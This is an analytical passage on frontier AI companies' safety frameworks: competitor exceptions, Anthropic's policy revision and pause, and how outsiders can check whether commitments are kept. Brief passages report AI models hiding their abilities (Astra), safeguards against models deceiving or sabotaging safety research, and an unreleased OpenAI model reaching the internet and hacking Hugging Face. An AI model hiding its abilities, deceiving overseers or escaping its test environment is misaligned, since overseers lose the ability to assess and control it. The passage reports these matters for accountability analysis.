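OpenAI has had a similar exception since April 2025. Its Preparedness Framework lets it lower the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are stronger.

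This is stricter than Anthropic's old footnote because OpenAI has to wait until a rival has acted, and has to remain more careful than that rival. But the second condition is not difficult to meet if the rival has almost no safeguards. An outsider could check whether OpenAI had announced a change, but would find it much harder to check its judgement about overall risk.

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework was looser. It described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said the company's own adoption of them might depend on whether other companies did the same. Google DeepMind did not commit in it to announcing such a decision or to staying ahead of the least careful developer. Anthropic's split between its own plans and its industry-wide recommendations was therefore not entirely new.

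### The case for revising

Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023, so he is partly criticising his own work. He begins with how little anyone knew when companies set the early thresholds. He had imagined that a model would cross a recognisable line and the evidence would then be strong enough to persuade governments to act.

In practice, there has been a wide grey area between risks shown to be low and risks shown to be high. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk of a model helping people make weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky thinks that if a company paused at such a point, outsiders would see it as raising a false alarm.

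The old policy would have required Anthropic to protect its models from state hackers once they reached the next thresholds. Its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that this would happen within two years. Karnofsky saw no realistic way to provide that protection by then without pausing, possibly for years, or slowing down almost as much. Rivals not far behind would see this as an opportunity. Anthropic argues that the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and that it would lose its ability to do safety research.

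Quartz (2026) reported in June that Anthropic thought a credible slowdown would need several leading labs in different countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI held that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must set the rules.

Finally, Karnofsky argues that leaving a promise in place when the company is unlikely to honour it does harm even before the company breaks it. If finding that a model has crossed a threshold would force Anthropic to stop, its staff have a strong reason to find that the model has not crossed it. He says he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" of this kind, though he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result. Such a promise could also mislead regulators into thinking that companies will control the risk by themselves.

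Williams and Freund reach a similar conclusion by comparing three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, kept it and later used the exception, or dropped it openly and added other measures. They prefer the third, although their first reaction to the rewrite was negative.

Karnofsky's own account also contains some evidence for strict promises. He believes Anthropic would not have made its models as hard to jailbreak without a policy very like the old one, which led researchers to prioritize the company's classifiers. He attributes this mostly to staff knowing that the company had publicly set the goal, and he expects the roadmap to have a similar effect. It may, but the earlier goals came with a threat to stop releases, so their success does not show that goals without that threat will work as well.

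### The case against

People value a promise made in advance because it should hold even when keeping it becomes hard. Anthropic dropped its promise when its leaders thought they might soon have to keep it. Karnofsky replies that waiting until the last moment would have sent a worse signal. He is probably right, but this defends the timing of the change more than the original promise. The critic who commented on his post says he had warned for some time that Anthropic could not secure itself against state hackers, and says its employees dismissed the warning.

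The old promise also made it more embarrassing to release a model without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund think that breaking it would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps regulators, but that there will not be the same reaction if the company admits to a high risk in a risk report and justifies the release anyway. They therefore think Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They are less worried than some critics because they always doubted that the company would pause.

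Another objection is that one company's exception makes the next one easier to justify. Suppose a careless company releases a model that helps people make weapons. Four others each reason that attackers already have such a model, so relaxing their own safeguards would add little risk. If all four relax them, attackers have five poorly protected models, and would still have four if a government shut down the first. OpenAI's condition about overall risk would prevent this only if OpenAI considered how other companies might respond.

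Exceptions for competitors became broader and more common between 2023 and 2026. This doesn't prove that the companies copied one another, since they faced the same competition. But Williams and Freund expect some companies to use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adopting its risk reports or roadmap. Karnofsky doubts that much would be lost, because he doesn't believe such a policy would make any leading company slow down significantly.

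Competition explains some of Anthropic's changes much better than others. No company can easily accept years of delay while its rivals continue, so there was a good case for withdrawing the promise of security against state hackers. But whatever its rivals did, Anthropic could have continued to tell the board about a release beforehand, notify the government about dangerous models and rehearse a pause. None of these would have been much of a burden. Williams and Freund similarly suggest that Anthropic could have promised minimum spending on its safety goals or board approval for its most capable models.

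They also argued that a company that blames competition should press harder for laws that bind everyone. Anthropic has since done more to promote such laws. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, and limits on the speed of AI development.

### Anthropic slows down alone

In that essay, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei also announced a delay that no rival had matched. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had postponed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Anthropic could extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. It was also moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety and security work.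 *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described the decision as a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

Amodei called the delay proactive and said no incident had caused it. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened, which suggests investors did not expect acting alone to hurt the company much. But Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 only three weeks earlier, and a six-week delay is much shorter than the years Karnofsky feared.

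The decision supports his view that a company can slow down without a fixed rule. But Anthropic chose when to stop and will decide for itself when it has done enough, which a rule would have settled in advance. Amodei still calls a general pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable. He writes that Anthropic "would stop" if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but an outsider could not tell when the company had reached that belief. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

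Amodei also wants companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help develop the next one. Anthropic will try this by itself, but with a wait of only 14 days.

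## Checking whether a commitment was kept

Outsiders cannot directly observe whether a company keeps most of the promises in its safety framework. If Anthropic began using a powerful new model for its own research after 10 days instead of 14, for example, nobody outside the company would see it. Outsiders have to rely on statements, documents and reports by people with better access, and some of these are much stronger evidence than others.

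### Five kinds of evidence

The table ranks evidence by how hard it would be for a company to make a broken promise look like a kept one.

| Rank | Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company's word, such as a spokesperson's statement | What the company claimed, and when | Whether the claim is true |
| 2 | A detailed company document, such as a system card | How the company tested or decided, in enough detail for others to find errors | What the company left out |
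| 3 | A named outsider's account that the company could have blocked, or whose terms are not public | That someone else looked, and what they reported | What the company may have kept them from reporting |
| 4 | An outsider's report that the company could not veto | Findings the company would rather not see in print | Anything the outsider had no access to |
| 5 | An official finding by a regulator or court | Whether the company broke a particular rule, often on evidence it had to hand over | Whether the rule asks for enough |

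A company document is more convincing when it contains something awkward for the company. OpenAI's admission that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra hiding its abilities is easier to believe than a general claim that its monitoring works. Details also let other people check a company's claims. METR could criticise the survey in Anthropic's risk report because it knew the sample size and the answer options.

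Companies often mention outside testers, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that system cards often omit the testers' methods and sometimes their names. Outsiders cannot question an unnamed tester, so when a company cites only "external experts", readers have just the company's word for the testing.

Some outsiders don't need an AI company's permission to disclose an incident. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that an intruder had carried out more than 17,000 automated actions in its systems, according to KQED. OpenAI had no say in that announcement. But although Hugging Face could describe the attack, it couldn't say whose models were behind it.

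Even a report that the company cannot veto may depend on what the company told its author. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits, with auditors relying more on information from the company at the lower levels. The best work of 2025 reached only the first level, and METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report that year was among the first to reach it. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and audits at the third and fourth levels were not yet feasible in January 2026.

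Even an accurate audit can mislead readers if they assume the system it examined is typical of the whole company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. For example, an audit of only OpenAI's public products in early July would have missed the research model that did most of the hacking. Findings also go out of date, sometimes within days, when a company changes a filter or connects a model to new tools.

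An official accusation is different from an official finding. In a multistate letter of 4 August 2026, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and her colleagues wrote that OpenAI "failed to confirm" that its testing environment was isolated. The California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) announced a lawsuit alleging that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested models without adequate safeguards. OpenAI can still contest the allegations in both documents.

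### What silence proves

A company that publishes nothing about how it protects its model weights may protect them well or badly. It has broken a promise by not publishing only if it promised to publish. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that only one of the eight White House commitments of 2023, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish.

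Silence from officials also reveals little about whether a company kept a commitment. When Fortune asked California's Attorney General in February 2026 about an alleged breach by OpenAI, his office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. A company cannot treat such an answer as clearance. A lack of reported incidents does not show that none occurred, since two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had not noticed the intrusions.

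Companies can also change a commitment without saying so, which makes their own summaries of changes unreliable. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of twelve developers' frameworks and found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. In their own accounts of the revisions, the companies failed to identify 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one.

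### Three systematic checks

A reviewer with inside access to a company could turn each promise into a specific control and check whether the company followed it. For example, a promise of internal review could become a rule that the safety group must record its decision before launch, and the reviewer could then look for the dated record. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) describes this method and warns that grading vague promises directly leaves much to interpretation. Researchers without inside access usually have to grade them directly.

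Wang and colleagues divided the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, each taken from the commitments' wording. They applied the questions to the 15 companies that signed in 2023 and to Apple, which signed in 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every question, using only what the company itself had made public by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

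The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, ahead of Anthropic (80%) and Google (77%), and Apple came last with 13%. Companies did worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government, because both had agreements that let the US testing institute examine their models.

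Some of the high scores are weak evidence that companies kept their commitments. Companies averaged 92% on helping users identify AI-made audio and images, partly because those that don't make such models passed automatically. The researchers also gave credit for a helpful step even if other conduct worked against it. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

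Trackers of the Seoul commitments differ mainly in how much they require. METR's list records only whether a signatory has published a framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts the eight signatories that had not published one, including all three Chinese ones, as having failed to keep their commitment.

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that ten of the sixteen original signatories had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise by the February 2025 deadline. It gave six companies an F, and its highest grade was a B-, for Anthropic. Meta and xAI are among the ten, although METR lists them as companies that published something. Both findings can be right, because the signatories promised more than publishing a document.

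For the Summer 2026 edition of its **AI Safety Index**, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, under 37 headings in six areas. It used public material and a survey, which five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, deciding for themselves how to weigh the evidence. The institute averaged their grades.

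Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba each got a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Besides promises, the index grades companies on military work, research into extreme risks and harm to users, so a company could keep every commitment it had made and still get a poor grade.

### Why the scores disagree

The table also includes SaferAI's assessment of how companies word their frameworks, and *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* from CRFM, a research centre at Stanford University. The index scores how much companies disclose about their data, their models and how people use them.

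| Study | What it measures | Evidence from | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Public evidence of the actions promised to the White House | Up to December 2024 | 83% | 80% | 67% |
| SaferAI | Wording of safety frameworks | 2025 | 33% | 34% | 21% |
| Stanford CRFM | Disclosure about data, models and use | 2025 | 6th of 6 | 2nd of 6 | 5th of 6 |
| Future of Life Institute | Expert view of safety practice as a whole | Up to June 2026 | C | C+ | D+ |

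OpenAI comes first in one study and last in another because the studies measure different things. The study of the White House commitments gives credit for arranging outside attacks on a company's models and reporting its safety tests, and OpenAI does both. The Stanford index also covers subjects such as training data, about which companies tend to reveal little. Its ranking includes only the six companies scored in every edition since 2023, so sixth place does not mean OpenAI is the least open company in the industry.

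Companies' rankings can also depend on which evidence researchers count. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, another scorecard, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues explain that they scored explicit commitments and ignored safety research and model cards, which other assessments count.

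Some of the differences also come from the assessors' judgement. Wang and colleagues asked only yes-or-no questions about published material, and their two scorers still disagreed on almost a quarter of the answers. The Future of Life Institute keeps its experts' individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much the experts disagreed.

### Whether the studies grade safety or disclosure

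Critics often object that such studies reward companies more for publishing than for being safe, and this is largely true. In the White House study, a company that acted on a commitment could still score zero if the researchers found too little public evidence of it. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it struggles to tell poor transparency from poor practice. It also has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful, so an independent study based on company documents is little more reliable than those documents.

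The index's timing shows how much public evidence can miss. Its experts ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, using evidence that ended five weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. By then OpenAI staff had already seen agents reaching the internet, but the public did not know. The index did identify a related weakness, and recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of using a model internally before staff began using it widely.

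The objection is weaker when a company promised to publish something, because then a study should grade disclosure. It also does little to justify saying nothing about security. Wang and colleagues found that at least one company had met each of their three requirements on model weights, so the others could probably reveal more without helping thieves. They suggest that companies report what they have done about each commitment six months after making it.

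These scores are most useful for finding gaps. If a company scores zero on weight security, a customer or legislator knows to ask about it. A three-point difference between OpenAI and Anthropic amounts to one question out of 30, so it isn't reliable evidence of which is safer.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the missing model card

Google let the public use Gemini 2.5 Pro from 25 March 2025 but did not publish a model card, its equivalent of a system card, until mid-April. In 2023 it had promised the White House that it would publish a report, including safety tests, on each significant new model it released. Google said that this release was "experimental", that it had already tested the model, and that it would publish the card when the model was generally available. It published the card somewhat before general availability. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused Google DeepMind of breaking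 its Seoul promises with this release, and the company said it was keeping its commitments.

The evidence of a delay is strong because nobody disputes the dates. People disagree about whether an experiment open to the public counts as a public release. It probably should, because people could misuse the model whatever Google called it, and because a company could otherwise postpone its report for as long as it called the model an experiment. But the White House text set no deadline, so it is clearer that Google went against the purpose of the promise than that it went against the wording.

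For about three weeks, the public had only Google's own statement as evidence that the company had done its safety tests. The delay does not show that Google skipped any of them.

### xAI's late framework

xAI met the Seoul deadline in February 2025 with a draft. It said it would publish a revised version within three months but took about six, finishing in August. In July, between the two versions, it released its Grok 4 model.

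The final version dropped the specific capability thresholds that were in the draft. Grok 4's results on cyber tests were above those thresholds, according to Stelling and colleagues. They also note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, despite committing in its framework to share test results.

xAI has said little publicly in its defence. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to the company, said after the launch that xAI had tested Grok 4 for dangerous abilities, and the company published a model card in August. It did not answer the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey.

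The evidence that xAI was late is about as strong as public evidence can be, because anyone can compare the dates with the promise. xAI's removal of the thresholds is more worrying but harder to interpret. The order of events is consistent with xAI removing them because its new model had already exceeded them, but the company may have had other reasons, and only its internal records would show why it did so.

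### GPT-5.3-Codex and California law

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and treated it as High in cybersecurity, its first launch at that level. OpenAI said in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold.

The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its Preparedness Framework and therefore violating SB 53. It argued that the framework requires special safeguards to stop models at this level from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before the launch.

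OpenAI denied this. According to Nolan, the company said the extra safeguards are needed only when high cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said the model had not shown such autonomy in tests and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. It also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the system card.

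Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker model had already scored highest of any model on tests of completing tasks independently. OpenAI says it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on substitute tests.

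OpenAI's position has two weak points. First, it could have rewritten the rule it found ambiguous before the launch, but instead it explained its interpretation in a document released with the model. Second, it assumed without proof that the model had dangerous cyber abilities, but did not make the same assumption about autonomy, where its tests were no more conclusive. Neither point proves a breach. A dated internal document showing that OpenAI already interpreted the rule this way before it tested the model would help its case considerably. No official finding has publicly settled the dispute.

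Calvin and the Midas Project made a similar accusation in July, after the Hugging Face break-in. They told Fortune (2026) that the unreleased model involved seemed to have reached the Critical cyber level. OpenAI's chief scientist later said the company had underestimated the model, which is not an admission that it was Critical. Outsiders had no system card for the model, so they could judge it only by what it had done.

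### What departing staff said

Employees can see company practices that outsiders cannot, and in autumn 2026 some left and spoke publicly. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *AISN #81* (2026). By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports (2026).

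Robinson's view deserves attention because someone who writes a company's safety reports is likely to know what was left out of them. But a company can have a broken culture without breaking a commitment, and his remark does not identify a rule that OpenAI violated. Coxon's warning is mainly a judgement about where the technology is heading, and a careful company could keep all its promises while still building something he considers too dangerous.

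A former employee's testimony is much stronger when it is specific. If the employee named a safety test that the company had skipped before a launch, an evaluator could ask for the results and the company would have to answer a factual question. General criticism is still a reason to investigate, especially if several people who worked separately describe the same problem.

People who resign in protest are likely to be more critical than the colleagues who stay. Those colleagues have salaries and shares to protect, which biases their reassurances. Former staff who say nothing may not be free to speak. The Future of Life Institute reports that Meta enforced an agreement that barred criticism of the company. It also reports that only two of the nine companies it graded, Anthropic and OpenAI, had published a whistleblowing policy.

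### Six commitments and the evidence for them

The table applies the ranking to one commitment of each main type. The rank shows how independent the evidence is, not whether it favours the company. For outside audits, the table uses Anthropic's promise to evaluators, because the White House accord's deadline for hiring an auditor has not yet passed.

| Commitment | Best public evidence | Rank | What is missing |
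|---|---|---|---|
| **Thresholds:** OpenAI applies the safeguards its framework requires to GPT-5.3-Codex | The system card, which gives OpenAI's interpretation of the rule | 2: detailed company document | Proof that OpenAI interpreted the rule this way before testing the model, and an outside test of its autonomy |
| **Weight security:** Anthropic protects its model weights from theft | Anthropic's account of reducing access and blocking outgoing traffic | 2: detailed company document | Results from an independent team that tried to steal the weights |
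| **Misuse safeguards:** OpenAI has adequate safeguards before it releases Astra | SecureBio's test, in which about one in six requests that Astra should have refused got a substantive answer | 3: named outsider's account | How dangerous those answers were |
| **Government access:** Google lets US officials test models before release | Google's statement that it shared 3.5 Flash Cyber with the government beforehand | 1: company's word | Confirmation from officials, with the dates and subjects of any tests |
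| **Outside audit:** Anthropic gives evaluators employee-like access | METR's two documents of November 2026 | 4: outsider's report without a veto | The evidence Anthropic redacted, and a case in which METR asks the company to stop something |
| **Incident reports:** OpenAI investigates incidents and works out whom it must tell | Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July, which OpenAI's later timeline supplements | 4 for the break-in, 2 for what OpenAI knew | An official finding on what OpenAI knew and when |

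No official finding supports any of the six. California's lawsuit could produce one on the Hugging Face incident, because a court can order OpenAI to hand over unpublished internal messages and logs. If the two sides settle first, the state may win changes at OpenAI without anyone establishing whether the company misled the public.
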